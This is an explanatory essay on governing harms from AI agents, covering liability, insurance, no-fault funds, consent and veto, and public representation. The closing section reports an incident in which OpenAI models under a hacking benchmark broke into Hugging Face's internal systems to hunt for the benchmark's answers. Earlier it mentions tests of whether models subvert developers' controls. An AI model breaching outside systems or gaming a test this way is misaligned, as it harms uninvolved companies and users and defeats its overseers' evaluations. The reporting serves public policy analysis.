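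Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. An agent would need the A-corp's digital certificate to make a contract or spend the A-corp's money, so those actions would be traceable to an owner. This could raise the share of victims who can identify the agent. But an agent could break into a booking system without showing a certificate, unless the website required one. And an A-corp with $1,000 in its account would be as judgment-proof as any other deployer with $1,000, unless the law requires it to hold more.

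### Compulsory insurance

Requiring deployers to carry liability insurance, as many places require of drivers, would address the problem of deployers who have too little money to cover the harm their agents cause. In the worked example, the insurer would cover the full $5,000. A premium that matched the risk would be $50 without the check and $10 with it, so even a deployer with only $1,000 would save $40 on the premium by adding the check.

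However, the insurer has to be able to see whether the check is in place. If it can't, it must charge every deployer the same premium, and the check saves the deployer nothing. Insurance doesn't solve the identification problem either. When only one victim in four claims, the premiums drop to $12.50 and $2.50, and the check is again not worth buying.

Weil and colleagues think the case for compulsory insurance is stronger for agents than for robotaxis. A company with a large robotaxi fleet can set money aside for a fairly steady stream of crashes, but an agent developer's liabilities could vary far more. They doubt a mandate would reach malicious users, especially those using models that anyone can download and run.

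Some possible losses are too large for any insurer to cover. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and a co-author of that report, has proposed punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's actual loss, in smaller cases that came close to such a disaster. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10 billion of harm, which is an expected loss of $10,000 that nobody could collect. Suppose it also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a related accident costing $100,000. Adding $10 million to the damages for the smaller accident would raise the developer's expected liability by the missing $10,000.

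The weakness is that a court would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been. With no past disasters of this kind to count, it could set the award far too high or far too low. Weil has also proposed compulsory insurance for training and deploying advanced systems, which would give insurers a reason to pay for better estimates.

### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays victims from a common pool without requiring proof of fault. Haykel points to two American precedents, no-fault car insurance in twelve states and an industry-funded national programme for vaccine injuries, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A fund for agents would need a fixed scale of payments for each kind of harm, such as unauthorised transactions or disruption to a business. Haykel suggests starting small, perhaps with financial agents and unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount.

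Such a fund could pay the three victims in four who can't tell whose agent harmed them, as long as they could show that it was an agent. It would be much worse at preventing harm, because if every deployer pays the same levy, buying the $30 check doesn't reduce what a deployer owes. Haykel also expects that if membership is voluntary, the safest developers would leave to avoid subsidising the others, and the fund would then have to charge more or pay out less. There is also little claims data for setting a levy, and agents can go wrong in many more settings than vaccines or cars.

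Keeping liability as a backstop would help. America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. No-fault car insurance instead leaves people free to sue over severe injuries. The oil-spill design looks better for agents. Victims would get their money early, and the fund would trace the agent, since it has more time and expertise than a victim such as a gym customer.

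### Useful agents, slow courts and harms beyond repair

Liability should sometimes keep an agent off the market, as with the $35 job that caused $40 of damage and expense. Critics say it will keep useful agents off too. Herbosch raises a more serious problem: some of an agent's benefits go to people who never pay for them. A company whose cars prevent crashes earns nothing from the cyclists who avoid injury. If it pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit, it may build too few cars. Reducing damages would shift the loss back to the injured, so Herbosch suggests that society cover part of the cost through subsidies or an insurance scheme.

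Weil and colleagues have a similar concern about robotaxis and describe opposing proposals. Mark Geistfeld would protect manufacturers from claims of defective design if tests before sale showed their cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones and buyers had been warned of the remaining risk. Matthew Wansley would make the company pay for every crash, whoever was at fault.

Waymo's figures suggest that Wansley's rule would be less of a burden than it sounds. By the company's own baseline, its cars have only about 12% as many injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as human drivers would. Having fewer victims to compensate would already partly reward the company for making its cars safer. If the injuries were equally costly and human drivers paid only when they were at fault, drivers who were at fault in more than about 12% of their crashes would still owe more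 than Waymo would for compensating every victim.

Small developers differ because one large claim could bankrupt them. Insurance helps by turning a rare, ruinous cost into a regular premium. Haykel also discusses giving developers limited immunity in return for outside audits. One version would block claims only from customers who had chosen the agent, leaving bystanders such as the gym's other members free to sue.

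Courts are also slow and expensive, and nobody will sue over a place on a waiting list. Presumptions, logs and funds would make claims cheaper, but probably not cheap enough to be worth bringing over a loss that small. For large numbers of tiny harms, Pigou's original idea of a charge collected by the state may work better than damages, even though it does not compensate the victims.

Money can't repair some harms. A family that receives a payment after a fatal crash has still lost someone. The economic argument still holds, because it requires only that the deployer face the cost. But a court has to put a figure on the loss, and if it values the $5,000 harm at $2,000, the check saves the deployer only $16 and the deployer skips it. Courts are most likely to make this kind of mistake with things that have no market price, such as health, privacy and reputation. Even when the figure is right,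 people who would have refused the risk at any price have no way to say so.

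## The case for consent and veto

If the law only requires deployers to pay for harm, a company can put a stranger at risk without asking her, and she can only file a claim afterwards. Supporters of consent object that this lets others take her safety at a price a court sets. In their view, an agent may put her at risk only if she agrees, so she can name her own price or refuse every offer.

The objection also covers people the agent never harms. The gym members whose reservations the agent could have cancelled lost nothing, so a liability rule gives them nothing, yet someone risked their places without asking. It is hard to say why that is wrong. *What's Wrong with Risk?* (Parr and Slavny, 2019) discusses two explanations of why imposing a risk that never turns into harm can be wrong. One treats the risk itself as a harm, and the other holds that it impedes the person's autonomy. The paper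 raises objections to both.

### Nozick on when payment is enough

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick pictured a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with her consent. He asked whether they may also cross it without her consent if they compensate her fully, leaving her no worse off than if they had stayed out.

One reason to require consent, rather than let people cross and compensate the owner later, is that full compensation gives the whole gain to the person who crosses. Suppose a delivery company would pay up to $500 a year to send robots across a homeowner's drive, and she would accept anything above $100. If they have to bargain, they will settle somewhere in between. If the company may cross first and compensate her later, it pays $100 and keeps the $400 gain. A court could try to award the price they would have agreed on,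 but Nozick thought the best way to discover that price was to let them negotiate.

Another reason to require consent is fear. In Nozick's example, a man who hears that someone received $2,000 for a broken arm might think the victim lucky. But if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promised $2,000 if it happened, he would spend the month afraid. The attacker could compensate his victim for both the fear and the broken arm, but the people he frightened and never attacked would get nothing. By contrast, most people wouldn't be nervous if they were warned that someone might take their car for a while and pay for the inconvenience. Nozick concludes that society may prohibit acts that people fear even when they know they will be fully compensated.

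A place in a gym class is more like the car than the arm. Being hit by a robotaxi is more like the arm, though Nozick adds that a small enough chance of a frightening event may not frighten anyone. Software can also do things that people dread without physically hurting them, such as publishing their medical records. Nozick mentions humiliation and disgrace among the harms that payment may not make less frightening.

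Some injuries cannot be compensated, and an agent's deployer may not have the money to compensate people for the rest. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair.

Nozick thought some boundary crossings could be permissible without consent. Sometimes nobody can know in advance who the victim will be, or reaching her would be far too expensive, for example because she is in a monastery under a six-month vow of silence. If getting consent would cost more than compensating her afterwards, and the act isn't one people fear, he was inclined to allow it with compensation. But he would not let efficiency decide every case, especially when the benefit is marginal, and he admitted that he had no precise principle for deciding when the benefit was large enough.

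This test may be stricter for AI agents than for people. The man in Melbourne presumably didn't know who was first on the waiting list, but the gym did and could have forwarded an offer. An agent can write such a message in seconds, so asking often takes the deployer little effort. It takes more effort for the people who have to answer, particularly if hundreds of agents write to them.

### Paying people for risk, and for restrictions

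An act that only might harm someone is a harder case. A theory of rights under which stealing a penny is a violation can't easily ignore a small chance of a large injury, and Nozick could not find a principled threshold for how much risk violates someone's rights. He considered three policies. Society could prohibit the risky act even if it turns out to harm nobody, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone injured, or allow it if he compensates everyone put at risk.

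People who are paid for being exposed to a risk can pool the money to compensate whoever is injured. Suppose a robot service exposes each of 10,000 pedestrians to a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $50,000 injury. Paying each of them $5 costs $50,000, enough to cover the one injury expected. Nozick thought paying everyone exposed could be fairer than paying only the injured, but that calculating and delivering so many small payments would be enormously cumbersome.

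He also thought that people who forbid a risk may owe compensation to the person they restrict. In his example, an epileptic forbidden to drive might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and the ban seriously disadvantages him in a society built around cars. Those who gain safety from the ban should make up the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to a manufacturer who has to give up an unusually dangerous process but still has other good ways to make a living.

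Under this principle, some vetoes would create obligations. Suppose a blind customer uses an agent because the gym's website doesn't work with her screen reader. If the other members ban agents, they probably owe her another way to book. The man on the waiting list would lose only convenience, so he would have no such claim.

Nozick developed these arguments to help show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights, and critics have attacked that attempt from the start. *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (Rabinowitz, 1978) calls Nozick's answer on risky acts "radically mistaken". *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that the attempt fails at every step. The points about fair prices and fear seem separable from his defense of the state, since they assume only that people have rights others should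 not cross at will.

### Do people treat chosen risks differently?

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much voluntariness affects the risks people accept. He assumed that accident records reveal the risks a society accepts, and plotted the risk of death from various activities against their estimated benefits, with one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his finding that the public accepts voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones, which is about the gap between the two curves.

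Otway and Cohen refitted the curves to Starr's data and found the ratio speculative. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had given natural hazards no benefit value, so their position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. He valued electric power at about $1,000 a year for each American, but another reasonable method gave about $100. On the refitted curves, voluntary risk rises with roughly the 1.8th power of benefit and involuntary risk with roughly the sixth power, so doubling the benefit would shrink the ratio about 18-fold, and the curves eventually cross. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk affected whether people accepted it.

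In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon directly about risk. Participants rated the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies, said how much safer each would need to be to count as acceptable, and scored it on nine characteristics, including voluntariness. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) report in *What makes risk acceptable* that the participants considered half of the existing risks too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. Participants did tolerate somewhat more risk from activities they thought more beneficial, as Starr had expected. Voluntariness mattered as part of a cluster of characteristics, since people tended to see involuntary risks as new, delayed and poorly understood too.

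Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans. The ranking of the risks had barely changed, but the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Involuntariness was now closely associated with dread and a lack of personal control, so the survey can't separate people's dislike of not being asked from their dislike of being helpless.

Some of its figures even conflict with Starr. Participants rated skiing the most voluntary of the 30 activities and nuclear power the least. Yet the 33 who had first judged risks wanted, on average, skiing to be about 12 times safer and nuclear power only 2.5 times safer. In a group that small, a few extreme answers could have moved these figures. Still, none of this supports a rule that a robotaxi must be a thousand times safer for pedestrians than for passengers. The moral argument for consent doesn't need such a rule,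 because a person can have a right to refuse a risk that most others would accept.

### Who could refuse

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a weekend away. In five minutes, the agent visits 20 websites, each holding the bookings of 5,000 customers. Getting permission from everyone whose booking it could conceivably damage would take up to 100,000 replies.

A veto for each individual therefore works only where an act affects someone identifiable. A booking system could refuse to cancel a reservation unless its holder agrees, which would have protected the customer in Melbourne without anyone sending a message. But that rule would not stop an agent from overloading the site, and a robotaxi company cannot ask every pedestrian on its route for consent.

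Owners can refuse on a much larger scale because one standing rule covers every visit, and an agent can check 20 such rules in a few seconds. Some websites already try to exclude agents. But an owner's interests may differ from its users' interests. A gym that sells more classes through agents may admit them even if its members would rather it didn't. An agent can also ignore the veto by breaking through a technical barrier.

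A town could decide whether to allow AI agents on its streets, as long as a higher level of government hasn't taken that power away. This works for robotaxis and delivery robots, which have to be physically present. It works poorly for software agents, because the user, the server and the person harmed may be in three different countries, and an agent finishes its task long before a council can meet.

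The most developed collective version is the principle of free, prior and informed consent for Indigenous peoples. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, relies on it throughout. "Free" means nobody uses threats or pressure, "prior" means the people are asked before the project is approved, and "informed" means they know what it involves. They decide as a group, through their own institutions, so not every member has to sign.

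How much power this gives Indigenous peoples varies with the issue. The Declaration says that nobody should relocate an Indigenous people, or store hazardous materials on its land, without this consent. For other projects affecting its land, the Declaration says states must consult the people "in order to obtain" consent, and governments and Indigenous organisations disagree about whether a refusal stops the project. The Declaration isn't a treaty, so its effect depends largely on national law.

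The principle applies naturally to a company that wants to fly delivery drones over Indigenous land, but it is harder to apply to records. The Declaration also recognises a people's right to control its cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, so a people might refuse to let agents copy recordings of its ceremonies. If a museum abroad keeps the recordings online, however, only the museum can block the agents, and the people's consent matters only if the museum asks for it.

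### Paralysis and trivial risks

Hansson's worry about a society of stalemates applies to any rule that requires permission for every risk. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, in their survey of the philosophical literature on imposing risk, call this the problem of paralysis. They add that the obvious alternative, comparing total benefits with total costs, faces Hansson's objection about who bears the costs.

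Most philosophers look for a position in between. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* starts from the view that imposing some risks on another person requires her consent and imposing others doesn't, and that whoever imposes a risk must at least sometimes compensate her if she is harmed.

It is natural to require consent only above some threshold of risk, but setting the threshold for each act isn't enough, because small risks add up. Suppose every agent action on a booking site has a one-in-a-million chance of cancelling your reservation. If agents take 1,000 actions there a day, you have about a 31% chance of losing a reservation within a year. Nozick saw this problem and noted that someone would need the authority to decide which small risks to allow. For agents, that probably means applying the threshold to a deployer's whole fleet or to all the agents on a site, which requires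 someone to count their actions.

Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds problems with both thresholds and the reply that compensation makes a risk permissible. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) suggests that probability may be the wrong measure of risk, and distinguishes it from a concept of risk based on what is normal. This distinction could matter for agents. An agent told to get someone into a full class may rarely cancel a stranger's place, but such a cancellation would not be abnormal.

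### One refusal against everyone's gain

Even above the threshold, a veto lets one person block something that would benefit everybody. In the earlier robotaxi example, a thousand riders gain $50,000 a year in total and a hundred cyclists lose $20,000. If each cyclist received $300, the cyclists would on average be $100 better off and each rider would still gain $20. But if every cyclist had a veto and two of them each demanded $20,000 on top of their losses, compensation would total at least $60,000. That is more than the riders gain, so the service would never open.

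Economists call this the hold-out problem. Nozick wanted people to be able to bargain for more than their bare losses, but that freedom also lets one of them ask for too much. Unanimous agreement can also fail when nobody is greedy. If each cyclist were 99% likely to accept a fair offer, the chance that all of them accepted would be about 37% with 100 cyclists and below 1 in 20,000 with a thousand.

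Majority consent removes the need for everyone to agree, but the result depends on who votes. If all riders and cyclists vote, the riders would win by ten to one without offering anything. If only the cyclists vote, the company has to offer terms that most of them accept. Up to 49 cyclists could lose that vote and still face a risk they refused, though they would share in the payment and would have had a chance to persuade the others.

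Another reply is to ask for consent to rules rather than to single acts. Nozick discusses a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death because each gains the same freedom in return. A gym could similarly ask new members to agree that agents may book places but may cancel only their own users' bookings. One decision would then cover any number of errands, and the Melbourne agent would clearly have acted without consent.

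Fried's exchange of risks is less fair to people who impose no such risk in return, such as Nozick's example of a child who dies in an accident before she is old enough to drive. Fletcher would compensate such people. Clicking through a long contract is also weak evidence that members accept a rule.

Instead of requiring actual agreement, contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule. Endörfer, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025), thinks banning beneficial everyday risks would mean giving up far too much, and that compensating victims is an important part of any compromise. But he argues that contractualism can't support that compensation if it judges rules only by people's prospects before anyone is hurt. Hayenhjelm and Wolff write that such theories struggle particularly with risks that are new and affect huge numbers of people, as risks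 from AI agents do.

### The risks that were already there

A veto over new technology protects existing technology, even if people never consented to that either. Pedestrians, for example, never consented to human drivers. If robotaxis injure fewer pedestrians, as Waymo's figures suggest, a town that refuses the cars on safety grounds is choosing more injuries, including some to people who voted to admit the cars.

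Supporters of consent could propose making refusals temporary. A town could refuse self-driving cars for two years and then have to vote again on the latest crash figures, which would also give companies a reason to publish them. This is a better answer than saying the town should have had a say over human drivers as well, which doesn't help the pedestrian who is hit next year. A time limit wouldn't suit every veto, though. Someone who doesn't want agents reading her medical records shouldn't have to keep repeating it, and safety statistics don't bear on her reasons.

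A veto also does not guarantee a free choice. A town with a failing budget may accept a risky test site for a sum that a rich town would refuse, and the developer can then cite the town's consent. Nozick thought a person may permit others to do anything to her, unless she has a duty to someone else not to. Hyams (2011) argues from rights in *When consent doesn't work* that there are limits to what consent can make legitimate, so one can accept rights without accepting Nozick's view.

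Forbidding poor towns to accept such offers would take away an option without giving them a better one. The law could instead set the same minimum payment and safety standard everywhere, so that developers gain less by looking for desperate towns, and require developers to pay for advisers the town chooses. Even then, a town that can't pay its teachers without the money would find it hard to refuse.

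## The case for representation

Most of the people a software agent could harm would be unable to trace it to get compensation, and a veto would not protect them because no one could ask their permission. They could still help write the rules that agents have to follow on the websites these people use.

Suppose members of the Melbourne gym had elected a few members to a committee that set the gym's terms for agents. The committee could have barred agents from cancelling other people's places, and no single member could have held out for a huge payment. Members who disliked the terms would have had to accept them.

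One argument for representation is about self-government. In *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017), the political theorist Mark Warren argues that people with no say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control. The idea goes back to a maxim of Roman law, that all should approve what touches all.

Another argument for representation is that it gives decision-makers more information. A user who decides alone can ignore harm to strangers, but a stranger who takes part in the decision has good reason to bring it up. She may also know things the managers don't, for example that some customers need a particular class to recover from surgery.

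### Who counts as affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, a 2007 paper by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, examines the principle, starting from the problem that a group can't settle by vote who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote.

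The principle is hard to apply because who is entitled to vote can depend on the result of the vote. Goodin's example was a British vote on whether to give 5% of national income to the country's former colonies in Africa. If the proposal passes, it affects millions of Africans, so they should have had a vote. If it fails, nothing changes for them, and on a literal reading they had no claim to one.

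Goodin's solution was to count everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, including the outcomes of proposals not yet on the agenda. Almost everyone in the world would then have a vote on almost everything, which he thought was right in theory. Critics answer that a principle that includes everybody can no longer be used to tell one electorate from another, which was its original purpose. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, acknowledged that people dismiss a worldwide electorate as wildly unrealistic, but pointed out that within countries, too, the laws that widened the vote came late in the process of becoming democratic. Early steps could therefore fall well short of a vote for everyone.

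AI agents make Goodin's problem worse. Engineers can map the valley a dam would flood if it broke, so planners can roughly list the people at risk before they decide. A robotaxi company can do much the same with its service area. A software agent chooses whom it interacts with as it works, so the list depends on the agent's choices as well as the voters'. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody could have invited the platform's users beforehand to help decide whether to run the agents.

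It is easier to enrol the people who use a space than the people a particular agent might affect. Gyms keep lists of their members and cities keep records of their residents, even if neither can tell which agents will turn up. Wikipedia already comes close to this, since the volunteers who maintain it also make its rules, though its readers have no part in making them. Such rules, like a website owner's veto, don't stop an agent that breaks in.

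Random selection is another way to represent the people affected when there is no list of them. Suppose agents will at some point harm 1 in 50 adults, and nobody knows which ones. A panel of 100 people drawn by lot has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If the group at risk is 1 in 1,000, such as people with a rare disability who depend on one booking site, the chance falls to about 10%. Small groups that face a large risk therefore need reserved places on the panel, or someone whose job is to speak for them.

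### Advice and shared power

Having a part in a decision can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to casting the deciding vote. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, set out the standard way to distinguish these in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

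The important line is between placation, where citizens may advise but the powerful keep the right to decide, and partnership, where citizens can negotiate and make trade-offs. Arnstein called consultation on its own a "sham" because it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what people say. Her top two rungs give citizens most of the seats or full control, which would let them refuse the agent outright. Representation without a veto therefore reaches the sixth rung at most.

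| Mechanism | Who chooses the members | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | The company or agency it advises | Whatever the host shows them | Nothing, unless the host agrees |
| Seats on a board | A defined group of voters, such as employees | The board's confidential papers | The decision, if they can win a vote |
| Citizens' assembly | A lottery, usually adjusted to match the population | Briefings and witnesses that the organisers arrange | Usually nothing directly, since it recommends |
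| Public-interest advocate | Usually a governor or other elected official | Documents the advocate can demand in a formal case | The arguments before a regulator, and any appeal |
| Negotiated benefits agreement | Local groups that come forward and that the developer accepts | What they can extract while bargaining | The terms of the project, by contract |

Advisory panels are the easiest form of representation to set up and to abolish. In 2019 Google announced a panel of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics, then disbanded it nine days later after employees protested about one of the members.

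Board seats offer stronger representation. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 staff, although the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Employees can vote because the payroll identifies them, but no such list exists of the people an agent might harm. Board members also have to keep company secrets, so a member who learned of a danger might not be free to tell the people she represents.

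Advocates are most useful when nobody can list the victims in advance. Most American states have an office that represents consumers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. Its lawyers can demand documents, question witnesses and go to court without any customer having to attend. An advocate could represent people affected by AI agents in the same way. But such an office needs a hearing to speak at, and no regulator holds one before somebody connects an agent to a booking site.

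In a benefits agreement, local groups bargain with a developer and sign a contract. In 2001 a coalition in Los Angeles won commitments on local hiring, affordable housing and parks from the company building an entertainment district beside the Staples Center arena. This is partnership in Arnstein's sense, but the groups appoint themselves. Critics of a similar 2005 agreement in Brooklyn complained that the developer had funded some of the groups that signed it. A robotaxi company could make such a deal with the neighbours of its depot. Such a deal is hard to imagine for a software agent, unless a website bargains on behalf of its users.

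### What participation has changed

Most of the evidence on whether participation changes decisions comes from environmental policy. In *Democracy in Practice* (2002), Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford coded 239 case studies of public participation in American environmental decisions, scoring each on criteria such as whether it brought public values into the decision, improved the decision's quality and reduced conflict. In a separate paper on the same cases, Beierle reported that participants in most of them had improved the decision or added new information and ideas, and that more intensive processes did better. Success was mainly associated with how the process was run, including how responsive the responsible agency was and how much control participants had.

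Newig, Jager and colleagues (2023) coded 305 cases and similarly found that decisions tended to protect the environment more when participants had more power over them. This gives some support to Arnstein's ladder, which she based on experience rather than measurement. However, both studies rely on cases that someone thought worth writing up, and officials who are already willing to change course may also be more willing to share power. The National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded in 2008 that participation improves decisions when done well but can make matters worse when done badly.

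Two citizens' assemblies show how much their influence depends on whether the host is ready to act. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, 150 people chosen by lot, produced 149 proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but the government weakened or dropped many. In Taiwan, where scammers were using AI to fake celebrity endorsements, the digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers in March 2024, and about 450 people joined an online assembly. In July the legislature passed a law that made platforms check who was behind such advertisements and share liability if they did not. The ministry was ready to make changes on this issue, though it might have proposed much the same law without the assembly.

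According to The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. In the best known of these, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers selected statements by vote, grouped and rewrote them by hand into a "constitution", and trained a model on it. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Constitutional AI* that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's own constitution, and did as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

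So public input did not reduce quality, but it changed Anthropic's products only slightly. The company said in March 2024 that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the concern that the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. That is a serious defect if the people most at risk are a minority. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in 2025 about how its models should behave, and also reported making some changes to its written rules.

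The exercise closest to the subject took place in November 2025, when Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. They used Deliberative Polling, in which a representative sample reads balanced briefings, questions experts and talks in small groups. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and became more open to riskier ones if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

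Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* mostly asked people to think as users. Its guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and telling them would protect outsiders too. A user's approval protects outsiders less, because a user may approve something that harms a stranger. Meta's account of the forum, updated in March 2026, lists no product changes.

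Another Meta forum that month, on AI glasses, dealt more directly with bystanders. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked participants who should decide whether people may wear the glasses in different places. It also used a control group, which is needed to tell whether the discussion or the news changed people's minds. According to *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab also used control groups in October 2025, when 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms.

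Others want assemblies that companies don't run. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly set the speed of AI development. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI developers and national governments. Independence would end the host's control over the agenda, but it would also remove the only party that could promise to carry out the result. Taiwan's assembly mattered because it had such a party.

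### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two leading developers gave access to a different kind of outsider. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't block them, but it can require redactions in certain categories. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

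OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project to examine the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access and may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

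These evaluators can find things that a citizens' assembly, a pedestrian or a gym member could not. Apollo Research is putting six people inside OpenAI for four months to check, among other things, whether models try to subvert the company's controls and whether anyone could detect it (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

But the companies choose the evaluators. Anthropic looks for expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company. Those are sensible criteria for an auditor, but the people at risk still have no part in choosing the evaluators or setting their questions. Apollo tests whether a model works against its developer. An agent that does what its user wants, even when this harms a stranger, could pass all of those tests.

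A dispute in Britain shows the gap. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its findings on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full text. In a letter sent on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused because the material could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

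Anthropic's reason has merit, since a leak could speed up the race that worries the committee. Still, an evaluator chosen by the company has seen evidence that elected representatives have not. One remedy would be to let a body such as Byrne's committee or a citizens' assembly appoint some of the evaluators and receive their full reports in confidence. At OpenAI, Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could include a member chosen by the public.

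### Approval for decisions already taken

The most damaging objection to participation is that it helps those who have already made their decision. A company that is going to sell agents anyway can hold a forum, adopt a few mild suggestions and say that the public was involved. The lowest rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, manipulation, includes committees that officials set up to win people's support for their plans.

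The 2025 forum on agents is open to this charge. Several of the companies behind it were already selling agents, and its questions assumed that people would use them. Speaking about an earlier forum, a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the commitment was "very real" but that the company was still working out how best to bring such input into its system. People who take part on those terms have no assurance that the companies will act on their input.

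Staying away doesn't stop the company, so people invited to join should set conditions first. The host should name a decision that is still open and say what would change its mind. It should answer each recommendation in public, and members should be free to publish their disagreement. The embedded evaluators negotiated some of these terms. Apollo Research is allowed to explain publicly what limited its work, and Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI refused. A citizens' panel could insist on the same rights, and if the host can't name an open decision, the people invited would do better to decline.

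Taking part can also put disapproval on the record. The members of the French convention met again in February 2021 to judge what the government had done with their proposals. They gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10, which made it hard for Macron to claim their approval.

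## Who has been harmed by software agents so far

All four answers depend on who gets hurt. The evidence on software agents consists of separate cases, and most of the well-documented ones date from 2026. For each case, it helps to know who was hurt, what they lost, when they found out, and who told them.

### Companies with security staff

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented victim. From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models moved through its internal systems. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability on a benchmark at the time, and according to OpenAI (2026), the models were searching for the benchmark's answers.

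Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts five customer datasets, which seemed related to the benchmark, plus a database and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and the breach has since led to lawsuits. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which made work for people whose data the agents never touched.

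Hugging Face's own staff and tools detected the intrusion. When the company announced it on 16 July, it had already told the police but did not know whose agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later.

OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which makes the company sound more alert than it was. An OpenAI security engineer told a conference in August that staff hadn't realised until Hugging Face's disclosure, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Both statements can be true. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) gives a timeline in which OpenAI employees began to see signs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone public.

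Few other victims could have investigated the way Hugging Face did. It used AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked much of the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the company ran an open model on its own hardware.

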